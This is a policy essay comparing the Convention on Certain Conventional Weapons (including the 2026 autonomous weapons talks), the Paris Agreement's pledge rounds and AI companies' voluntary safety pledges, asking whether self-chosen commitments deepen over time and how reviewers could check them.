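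Protocol III gained two important parties in the United States and France, but both governments qualified their acceptance. Its most demanding rule bans dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft on military targets located among civilians. The United States exempted itself from part of this rule by reserving the right to drop them if it judged that other weapons would cause more casualties or damage. France declared that it did not consider air-dropped incendiary weapons any more likely to hit indiscriminately than those launched in other ways.

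### Mines and cluster munitions go elsewhere

Many governments had wanted the 1996 talks to ban antipersonnel mines outright. When the talks produced only tighter limits, Canada invited willing states to negotiate their own ban and challenged them to sign it by the end of 1997. They signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa that December. It has about 160 parties, more than the CCW. They have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, so the treaty clearly had depth for many of them.

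A strict treaty on mines therefore covers most of the world, and a looser protocol covers most of the military powers outside that treaty. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, took a similar route at first. CCW members could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, which now has about 110 parties. The CCW kept working on its own protocol, and by 2011 it had a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The United States supported the draft and said it would immediately outlaw more than two million American cluster munitions. The talks collapsed after about 50 governments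 rejected the draft, many because it would give legal cover to weapons they had just agreed to ban.

It is hard to know whether these governments were right. The American defence department promised in 2008 to stop using its less reliable cluster munitions after 2018, but abandoned the promise in 2017. A protocol might have made it harder to keep all the older stock. But the last American manufacturer stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, partly because the political climate made export sales difficult, even though the United States had never joined the 2008 convention. That political pressure might have been weaker if the UN's own forum had approved the newer models. Even so, it did not stop the United States from sending cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023.

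### Why block a rule one need not join?

A CCW member can decline any protocol, but it can also stop the other members from adopting one. Members can have the first power without the second, as in the ILO, which adopts texts by majority vote and lets each member choose which to join. Consensus is hard to reach in a group as large as the CCW. If each of the 128 members had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, there would be only a 28 percent chance that nobody objected, while a two-thirds majority would be practically certain. Real objections are not independent, and a government that dislikes a text may keep quiet if it expects another to block it.

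Consensus alone can't explain why growth stopped, because members also worked by consensus in 1995, 1996, 2001 and 2003. The rule blocks a proposal only when at least one government is determined to say no. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government's reason for blocking one is not obvious.

One possible reason is stigma. A ban can make a weapon disreputable even for states that reject it, because suppliers, banks and allies may no longer want to be associated with it. The manufacturer's exit from cluster bombs suggests that this effect is real. But an outright refusal to negotiate can backfire for a government that mainly fears stigma, as the refusals on mines and cluster munitions led to stricter treaties elsewhere. Such a government may do better to keep the talks going without letting them reach a ban.

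Customary law is a less convincing explanation. A rule that states generally follow and regard as legally required can become binding on states that never signed a treaty. But a state that consistently objects while a custom is forming can usually stay exempt without blocking a protocol. Custom would be a bigger worry if a protocol claimed to restate existing law, since states outside it might then be told that they had been bound all along. The drafts of November 2026 give this explanation little support. They gained more language about codifying existing law as treaty supporters made concessions, whereas Russia's last reported objections were to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

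A concern about precedent fits the events of 2011 best. The governments that blocked the cluster munitions draft could have declined to join it, and most already had a stricter treaty, but they did not want the CCW to endorse a weaker standard. By similar reasoning, a military power could block a strict protocol because it would make the next restriction harder to resist. It is uncertain whether this explains the resistance to rules on autonomous weapons, because governments have publicly given other reasons.

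### The autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A group of government experts has discussed such weapons in the CCW since 2017, and in 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles. In 2023 members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in a UNODA report. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. American and Russian representatives had removed some safeguards from the draft, including provisions on ethics and oversight, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

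In October supporters of a treaty put forward two timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks. A UN General Assembly committee then called for negotiations on an "instrument" by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

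The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, and Russia blocked the agenda.

A clear majority supported Schialer's plan earlier in the week, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to Jurist. If all 98 belonged to the CCW, they would make up 77 percent of its members, well above the share the ILO needs to adopt a convention.

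Russia argued that existing humanitarian law, which restricts how armies may fight, covers autonomous weapons. It also cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms and largely wanted to leave controls to individual states, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

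The proposed mandate then weakened step by step (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
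| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

On Friday night, supporters had also offered a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and later dropped the presumption. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended shortly before five in the morning with the last version in the table. The experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

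Accounts of who was responsible differ. Løvold, whose newsletter is published by a group campaigning for international law on such weapons, blames both the United States and Russia. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the American delegates were seeking a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The same summary lists France and Germany among the countries that resisted a new law, though both had joined a 50-state call in October for a strict mandate to negotiate a protocol, so it is unclear how firm the majority was. Some governments may have found it easy to support a treaty they expected Russia to stop.

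The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate calls for a complete instrument, while the 2023 mandate called only for elements of one. But after nearly a decade of expert talks, the instrument's legal force is as undecided as it was in 2023.

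### Leaving the forum or keeping the military powers inside

Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating autonomous weapons must now negotiate in another forum. The mines and cluster munitions treaties are the obvious precedents. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The Arms Trade Treaty is another precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote less than a week later. China joined in 2020, which shows that a treaty adopted outside a consensus forum can still gain a major power later.

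China reportedly expressed support for a new protocol on autonomous weapons, or at least a willingness to accept one. A treaty made outside the CCW would be much more valuable if China joined than if its only members were states without such weapons. The treaty could also legally bind its members, unlike political declarations on military AI.

The case for staying with the CCW is that the United States and Russia belong to it and are unlikely to join a strict treaty adopted over their objections. Countries that expect to fight an army equipped with autonomous weapons may then be reluctant to give up their own. The five European states that left the Mine Ban Treaty were willing to go without mines for years, until they came to fear an attack from a neighbour that still had them. Countries could be even less willing to go without autonomous weapons if these bring a large advantage in battle.

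Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons than it did against mines. A mine or a cluster bomb is a distinct object that inspectors can count and manufacturers can stop making. A software setting may determine whether a drone selects its own target, and the same drone can be legal under human control. To put pressure on states that had not joined, an outside treaty would need rules that people could check, perhaps on exports or on tests before use.

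Governments could pursue both a CCW protocol and a separate treaty, since nothing in the new mandate prevents them from starting separate talks before 2028. Mines are an encouraging example, because the looser CCW protocol was already in place when the stricter treaty was signed. With cluster munitions, the strict treaty came first, and its supporters then blocked a weaker protocol that might have restrained the United States. States that start a separate treaty on autonomous weapons would do well to agree beforehand to tolerate a weaker CCW protocol, provided it does not claim to authorise what their own treaty bans.

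Staying also has a drawback. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. If armies build their plans around autonomous weapons in the meantime, the same protocol will require far more of them in 2028 than it would have in 2026. But a bad experience with such weapons could make governments more willing to accept limits.

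### What would settle it

The CCW's early record shows that a menu can gain stronger rules, but not that the growth had much depth. The long gap since 2003 has at least two plausible causes. The remaining weapons may be too useful for military powers to give up, or relations between those powers may have become too hostile for agreement even on modest rules.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing every weapon that members have proposed to regulate since 1980, including the proposals that failed. They would need to estimate from budgets and military manuals how useful armies thought each weapon was at the time, then check whether perceived usefulness or relations between Washington and Moscow better predicted the result. Even a careful comparison would leave much doubt because there are so few protocols.

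The instrument due in 2028 would allow a more direct test of depth if someone records the baselines now. The American defence department already has a policy requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An instrument that only repeated this would require nothing new of the United States, however many states adopted it. A useful record would list what each major power's rules allow today, which autonomous weapons it is buying and who it sells them to.

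Separating the effect of consensus from that of free choice would require a protocol that a majority could adopt and any state could decline. The CCW is unlikely to allow that, but a treaty made elsewhere would come close. If the major powers joined it within about fourteen years, the time France and the United States took to accept the incendiary protocol, the consensus rule would look like the main obstacle. If they stayed out but cut their purchases or exports, stigma would be part of the reason. If they stayed out and carried on as before, the main obstacle would be their unwillingness, which a different voting rule would not remove.

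## Do self-set pledges rise from round to round? The record of the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, a government can promise more without anyone else's consent, unlike in the conventional weapons talks. Each government writes its own climate pledge, officially called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. There have been three rounds so far. The outlook improved considerably between the first and second rounds, but hardly at all between the second and third.

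### What is binding and what is not

| Article | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Submit a pledge every five years | Binding, but the government chooses the level |
| 4 | Make each pledge go beyond the last | A stated expectation |
| 4 | Meet the pledge | Not binding, though the government must take measures aimed at meeting it |
| 13 | Report emissions and progress, normally every two years | Binding, with more leeway for poorer countries |
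| 14 | Take stock of collective progress every five years, first in 2023 | Does not grade individual countries |
| 15 | Answer to a compliance committee | The committee can advise and help but not punish |

A government that promises a 30 percent cut and manages 20 has not necessarily broken the Paris Agreement, but one that submits no pledge has. The agreement was written this way partly so that the United States could join. On the last day in Paris, the American delegation found that the final draft said rich countries "shall" have economy-wide targets. That wording might have required the Senate's approval, so the delegation got it changed to "should".

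In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice read the agreement more strictly. It said that governments do not have complete discretion over their pledges and must take real care to make them as ambitious as they can. The opinion may help people who sue their governments in national courts, but it gives the compliance committee no new powers.

Governments often miss even the binding deadlines. The latest pledges were due in February 2025, but only 22 countries had submitted one by 19 June, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Mid-year check on 2035 climate plans* (2025). Reporting has also been slow to start. More than nine years after governments adopted the agreement, just over 100 parties had filed the progress reports summarised in UN Climate Change's *Transparency report highlights real-world Paris Agreement implementation* (2025).

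### Three rounds in numbers

Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world would warm by 2100 if governments kept their pledges, and how much if they only continued their current policies.

| | 2015 | 2020–21 | Due in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that submitted | More than 180 | 151 by November 2021 | 154 by August 2026 |
| Countries that raised their targets | No earlier pledge to compare | About half of those UNEP had checked by September 2021 | No clear count, because the target year changed |
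| Warming if governments keep their pledges | 3–3.5°C | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |
| Warming under current policies | Around 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |

The figures for the last round come from UNEP's October 2026 report, as described in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), and the figure of around 4°C is from Dawn. Small differences between years mean little, since UNEP's estimate for current policies rose to 3.1°C in 2024 and fell back to 2.8°C a year later, a drop three times as large as the improvement in pledges since 2021.

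It is hard to count how many governments strengthened their targets in the latest round because most of the new pledges are for 2035 instead of 2030. Suppose a country promised to cut emissions from 100 to 80 between 2020 and 2030, and now promises 75 by 2035. The new target is lower, so the government can say it has made progress, but the promised pace of cuts has halved from 2 units a year to 1.

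The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the yearly change in energy-related carbon dioxide emissions that each round implied. It found that the 2016 pledges implied emissions would grow 0.6 percent a year, while the pledges made around the 2021 Glasgow summit implied they would fall about 1 percent a year. The new pledges imply annual growth of 0.4 percent, or a fall of 0.3 percent if poorer countries also carry out their conditional pledges, which typically depend on outside help.

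Much of this reversal comes from the United States, whose abandoned pledges the IEA no longer counts. The country produces about an eighth of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide, and its Glasgow-era target implied cuts of roughly 5 percent a year. If its emissions stayed flat, growth in global emissions would be about 0.6 percentage points higher, a little under half of the change between the two rounds. The rest of the change suggests that other governments, taken together, did not speed up either.

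The averages also combine very different promises. According to the IEA, under the new pledges, energy emissions would fall by 5.5 percent a year in advanced economies and grow by 2.6 percent in developing ones. Some poorer countries have nevertheless accepted stricter kinds of target. Nigeria used to promise cuts relative to a forecast of rising emissions, but now promises to emit 32 percent less in 2035 than in 2018.

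UN Climate Change, the agreement's secretariat, is slightly more optimistic about the total emissions cut. Its October 2026 synthesis found that the latest pledges would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 6 percent between 2019 and 2035, or 9 percent with the conditional ones, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). A year earlier the secretariat had estimated 10 percent, but it had to guess at many missing pledges and still counted the American one. UNEP puts the cut at 11 to 15 percent, partly because it starts from 2025, when emissions were higher. The IEA counts only carbon dioxide from energy. All three estimates are far from a path that would bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, which UNEP calculates would require a 45 percent cut by 2035.

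The UN's development agency, UNDP (2026), rates the new round more highly. It describes "a decisive shift in quality", with pledges that cover more of the economy and include more concrete plans. Such plans may make pledges easier to carry out and check. But UN agencies had helped prepare 61 of the 128 pledges submitted by the end of 2025, so UNDP was partly judging the UN's own work.

### How far the pledges go beyond current policy

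Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who co-wrote the UNEP report, observes that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, while those on track have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve. This is the selection effect that Downs and colleagues described.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) offers a rough measure of the pledges' depth, meaning how much they would add to what governments are already doing. It excludes any 2030 or 2035 target that is weaker than what the government's existing policies would achieve. The remaining targets reduce projected warming only from 2.7°C to 2.6°C. This probably understates what the pledges have done, because a government may have adopted some of its existing policies to meet an earlier pledge.

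Governments' longer-term promises are much more ambitious. Including their long-term targets, many of which are for 2050 or later, lowers projected warming to 2.1°C. Most of today's leaders will be out of office by then, so they give up little by making these promises. A long-term goal can still help if it leads a government to tighten its next pledge. The IEA found that 38 of the 41 advanced economies with net zero goals have pledged to cut energy emissions at least as fast as those goals require.

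Measures of progress can also improve because the target has been loosened. The gap in 2035 between all current pledges, including conditional ones, and UNEP's 1.5°C path is now 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. It would have been 25 billion on the path UNEP used a year earlier, according to the executive summary republished in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The difference of 9 billion tonnes comes from the change of path, not from government action. UNEP replaced the old path because delay had made it unattainable, and the new one allows warming to peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before it falls.

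### Cheaper technology, new methods or the agreement

Projected warming under current policies has fallen by more than a degree since 2015, but the Paris Agreement may not be responsible for all of that drop. UNEP's latest report lists several causes but does not estimate how much each contributed. Solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, fossil fuels grew more slowly than expected, and climate policies reduced emissions.

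Projected warming under the pledges fell by about 0.3°C between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 emissions gap reports. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of this to changes in method and projects that the American withdrawal will cancel another 0.1°C. That leaves at most 0.1°C for new pledges and policies, and the 2026 report revised the projection upwards.

UN Climate Change makes a much larger claim for the whole decade. Its head, Simon Stiell, reported in late 2025 that the pledges would put emissions in 2035 about 12 percent below their 2019 level, whereas projections from before the agreement showed a rise of 20 to 48 percent. But those projections were based on scenarios with little or no climate policy. Solar panels have become much cheaper than most modellers expected, so some of the difference would have appeared without the agreement.

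The trend before the agreement gives another rough baseline. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate after 2015, they would have reached about 64 billion tonnes in 2025 instead of 58.4 billion. This baseline also overstates the agreement's effect, because the rapid growth in China's emissions had already slowed before 2015 and the pandemic later interrupted growth everywhere.

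The agreement may have helped make solar power cheaper by giving governments more reason to subsidise it, as Hale's argument implies. But much of the early investment came before 2015, and China had its own industrial reasons for building solar factories. Cheaper technology therefore probably explains much of the improvement, and nobody has shown how much of the improvement the agreement caused.

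### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the rules did not allow the United States to give notice until November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, on the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021 and promised in April to cut emissions to half their 2005 level by 2030. In December 2024 his administration added a target of cutting them 61 to 66 percent below the 2005 level by 2035. Trump started the second withdrawal the next month, and it took effect in January 2026.

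No other country left the Paris Agreement after either US exit, and most large economies did not openly lower their pledges. In September 2020, six weeks before the first exit, China announced that it would become carbon neutral by 2060, and the European Commission proposed raising the EU's 2030 target from a 40 percent cut in emissions to 55 percent. In the latest round, the EU pledged a cut of 66 to 73 percent by 2035, and China promised its first absolute cut, 7 to 10 percent from its peak.

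Brazil was one exception. Its 2020 update kept its old percentage cut for 2030 but applied it to a higher estimate of past emissions, so it could emit more. Its president at the time was hostile to climate policy, so the American exit may not have been the reason. Climate Action Tracker says that Canada and New Zealand, like the United States, are now rolling back their climate policies "at a staggering level". Governments can weaken their policies without changing their pledges, so the pledges alone would be a poor guide to whether others are following the American example.

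Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to warming by 2100, a small but not negligible direct effect. The United States also increased its emissions by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country, while all the other large G20 economies either cut their emissions or slowed emissions growth.

The calm response to the United States' exit does not prove that the agreement is robust. In the six-party model, parties that set their own pledges do only what is in their own interest, so they have nothing to withdraw when another party leaves. Parties that were making sacrifices for one another would have had more reason to retaliate. Defenders of free choice could answer that countries that have built wind farms and won over voters no longer need the United States to give them a reason to act. The pledges would survive the exit under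 either explanation, and observers could tell the two apart only if governments were promising well beyond their baselines.

### Promising more without doing more

A laboratory experiment, unlike a treaty, lets researchers compare groups with and without a review process. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016) did this in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*, in which people played in groups for real money. Each group chose a collective target, and its members pledged individual contributions and then decided how much to contribute.

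The review affected targets and pledges more than contributions. Where it raised average contributions, the increase was fairly small. If, for example, each player would pledge 4 and contribute 2 without a review, but pledge 5 and contribute 2.2 with one, anyone who looked only at the pledges would report a 25 percent increase. Contributions would have risen by only 10 percent, and the share of the pledge that each player contributed would have fallen from 50 to 44 percent.

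Under the Paris Agreement, the three quantities correspond to the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, pledges that would lead to 2.6°C and policies that would lead to 2.8°C. Governments have so far fallen short mainly by pledging too little. The experiment suggests that embarrassing them into larger pledges might only widen the gap between pledges and policies. But a laboratory game leaves out much that could make real pledges more effective, including courts, investors and voters who remember what a government promised.

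### When would a government promise more?

The economist Bård Harstad explains in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2023) why a country might pledge more than its narrow interest calls for. In his model, each country proposes only its own contribution, and there is an agreement only if all of them accept the whole set. A country that offers too little risks a rejection, which would delay an agreement it wants. Because it is unsure how long the others are prepared to wait, it offers somewhat more than it would alone, as if it gave some weight to their interests.

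A simplified version fits the six-party model. Let w be the weight that a party gives to each other member's benefit, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as its own. If all six take part, each chooses an effort of

1 + 5w.

A weight of 1 gives the joint optimum of 6, and a weight of 0.4 gives 3, the modest effort at which all six are willing to stay. Harstad's model likewise suggests that pledge and review leads to smaller contributions but attracts more participants, which is roughly how Paris differs from the Kyoto Protocol.

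The model explains how the agreement began better than it explains how pledges would rise. In 2015 most governments announced their pledges before the Paris conference, and could in principle have refused an agreement if they thought others were offering too little. Nobody can accept or reject the later pledges. If a government expects no rejection, w falls towards 0 and its effort returns to 1. Even with a working veto, effort stays at 3 from one round to the next unless costs, benefits or the parties' patience change.

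Håkon Sælen, Jon Hovi and colleagues (2020) instead simulated governments that respond to what others promise and deliver. *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* found that the world would probably meet the 2°C goal only under a very narrow set of conditions, and that even a temporary US withdrawal made that set much narrower. Other countries would then have to raise their pledges at the first opportunity, fulfil them almost completely and retain great confidence in the agreement's institutions.

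Keeping pledges matters a great deal when parties respond to one another's efforts. Suppose each government pledges 10 percent more than the average effort it saw in the last round. If everyone delivers in full, effort grows by 10 percent a round. If everyone delivers only 90 percent of what they pledged, effort falls by 1 percent a round, even though every government pledges more than the previous round's average.

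In the simulations, an American exit at first increased emissions mainly in the United States, but eventually increased them even more in other countries. The actual record does not show this so far, though few governments have had time to respond to the second exit with a new pledge. The simulated result depended heavily on how strongly governments reciprocated, and real governments may respond more to energy prices and elections at home.

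### Which pledges experts believe

In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg asked 829 diplomats and scientists who work on climate policy to rate the ambition and credibility of countries' pledges. These experts tended to rate more ambitious pledges as more credible. They rated Europe highly on both measures, while the United States and Brazil ranked near the bottom for credibility. China and India had less ambitious pledges, which the experts expected them to meet.

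This counts against the view that parties keep only easy promises. If that view held everywhere, experts should have had the most doubts about Europe. The quality of a country's political institutions best explained the differences in credibility. A government that expects its successors to continue its policies can make a demanding promise that others believe. An American president's pledge may last only until the next president takes office, as the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement showed.

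The survey measures expert opinion rather than what countries did, and Europe's pledges look easier to anyone who believes that European voters want emissions cuts for their own sake. But the survey suggests that researchers should judge a pledge by more than its level and the penalty for breaking it. The equivalent question for a company is whether it would keep a safety promise under a new chief executive, after a bad financial quarter or after a takeover.

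### Measurable effort and rounds of a useful length

Climate pledges have a common unit, the tonne of greenhouse gas, and outsiders can estimate much of what a country emits from its fuel use. Even so, UNEP's estimate of total emissions for 2025 has a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 billion tonnes, so the slight fall it found since 2024 might have been a rise. Reviewers need several years of data to tell whether emissions are rising or falling.

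Nothing comparable exists for AI safety. A lab can count its tests, its safety staff or the computing power it uses for safety research, but it could double any of these without making its models safer. Reviewers can't wait for the outcome either, because the worst accidents are rare or have never happened. They could measure narrower things, such as how many days outside testers had with a model before release or what share of internal use the lab monitored. If a pledge includes such a number, reviewers can see whether it rises or falls. But labs might improve the number and neglect what nobody counts, much as governments can submit a stronger pledge while weakening their policies.

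Five-year rounds would also be far too long for AI. A lab that released a major model every four months would release 15 between one pledge and the next. The first global stocktake ended in late 2023, more than a year before the next pledges were due, and an AI review that old would describe models people no longer used. Labs could instead renew their pledges with each major release, or every six months if they keep their strongest models for internal use.

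Shorter rounds would allow pledges to be compared more often and corrected sooner, but labs would have less time to build better precautions before they had to promise more. Labs would also have more opportunities to weaken their pledges. The Paris Agreement partly guards against this, since Article 4 lets a government revise its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", though this did not stop Brazil from weakening its pledge. If labs could tighten a pledge immediately but had to announce any loosening months in advance, customers, staff and governments would have time to object.

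There are only a few frontier AI labs, so a small team of reviewers could examine every lab's pledge in detail in each round, whereas the Paris process must deal with more than 190 parties. The labs would have to give the reviewers enough access to do this, because a review that depends on what each lab chooses to disclose would have the same weakness as the reports governments send to the ILO.

### What would settle it

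The Paris record supports the claim that an easy first round can lead to a stronger second one. It gives much less support to the claim that pledges keep getting stronger after that, because five years of further pledging have barely changed the outlook. The record also lacks a good estimate of what each government would have done anyway.

Before the next pledges are due in 2030, independent modellers could publish a forecast of each country's emissions under its existing policies, along with the prices they assumed for solar panels, batteries and fuel. In 2035 they would rerun the forecast with the actual prices. Cheaper technology alone could not explain any reduction beyond the rerun forecast, and researchers could check whether that reduction was larger in countries that had pledged to go well beyond the original forecast.

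Comparing industries would also help show whether the pledges reduce emissions. Solar power is now cheap enough to spread without a pledge, but clean steel and cement still usually cost more than the ordinary kind. If emissions fall only where clean technology is cheaper, the pledges are probably adding little. The case for the agreement would be considerably stronger if governments with specific pledges on steel and cement cut those emissions faster than similar governments without such pledges.

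The effect of review may be the easiest to test. Expert teams cannot examine every country's progress report at once, so they review some governments months before others. If the UN assigned the order at random, researchers could see whether reviewed governments tightened their policies more than similar governments still waiting. A change in pledges alone would match the laboratory result, while a change in policies would be evidence that pledge and review can make governments do more.

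## Which safety promises AI companies made, and which they kept

AI companies don't have to report on most of their safety pledges, whereas governments must report their emissions under the Paris Agreement. Most of the evidence on whether companies keep their pledges therefore comes from what they choose to publish. Judging by that evidence, the leading labs have kept more of their promises than other signatories, but it is hard to tell how much they would have done without the pledges.

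### Five pledges since 2023

| Pledge | Companies | Notable absentees | What each company can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | xAI, Mistral, every Chinese developer | How to carry out eight loosely worded promises |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 at first and later 20, three of them Chinese | Apple, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Its own risk thresholds |
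| EU code of practice (2025) | 21, plus xAI for one chapter | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Which of three chapters to sign |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | How its internal safety controls work |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No signatories; contributors from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Meta and xAI are not among the companies named | Nearly everything |

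Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in all five.

In the 2026 accord, companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Donald Trump, who signed it alongside the company leaders, called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is too recent for a fair test of whether the companies will keep it.

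The Dumfries House Principles are the least demanding of these pledges. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published the principles on 4 December. According to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), they call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier" and for a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. They would also leave humans responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). But the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement, as Faisal (2026) notes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*. A company could halve its safety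 testing and still call itself prudent, and nobody could show that it had broken its commitment.

### One Seoul promise, many thresholds

The Seoul commitments are more specific because each company must set its own risk thresholds. However, Tech Monitor reported at the time that the companies did not agree on a common definition of these thresholds.

Suppose tests show that a model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure from 5 to 15 percent. Two labs could respond differently and both keep their Seoul promise, because each set its own threshold. A lab that set its threshold at any doubling of novices' success rate must add precautions or hold the model back, while one that set it at success by half of all novices can release the model immediately.

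The promise to publish a framework at all is easier to check. The UK government announced that the companies would release their thresholds before the Paris AI summit in early 2025. By late 2025, only 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the eight that had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). So at most 12 signatories met the deadline, and possibly fewer, because the count includes any frameworks published after the summit.

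Publishing a document is one of the easiest promises for a company to keep, so a failure rate of at least 40 percent is striking. Some of the eight companies may have had no frontier model to write about, which would make the lapse less dangerous but would also mean that their signatures had added little.

A company can also keep the promise by publishing a thin framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against risk-management standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the 12 would have scored 54 percent, so companies could do much better without inventing new practices, although adopting them all at once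 would cost more than any of the companies was spending.

These grades measure how demanding the frameworks were, not whether companies followed them. A company that scored 8 percent may have kept its Seoul promise in full, because that promise did not require most of what the graders looked for. Stelling and colleagues add that many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. The grades date from December 2025, and Anthropic, for one, has since replaced its framework.

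### How xAI and Meta used the European menu

Companies cannot set their own terms under the EU code because 13 independent experts wrote it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few with the most advanced models.

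xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, the company said that it supported AI safety but that other requirements in the law and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions "an over-reach". Meta refused all three chapters. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported.

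In September 2026, the European Commission still listed xAI for one chapter and still did not list Meta. Both companies must comply with the AI Act regardless, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Letting companies sign chapters separately therefore brought in xAI but not the other reluctant company. Given its objections to the rest of the code, xAI would probably have refused to sign all three chapters. But it gave up little by signing the safety chapter, because it had already promised a safety framework at Seoul and the law imposes safety duties on developers of the most advanced models whether or not they sign.

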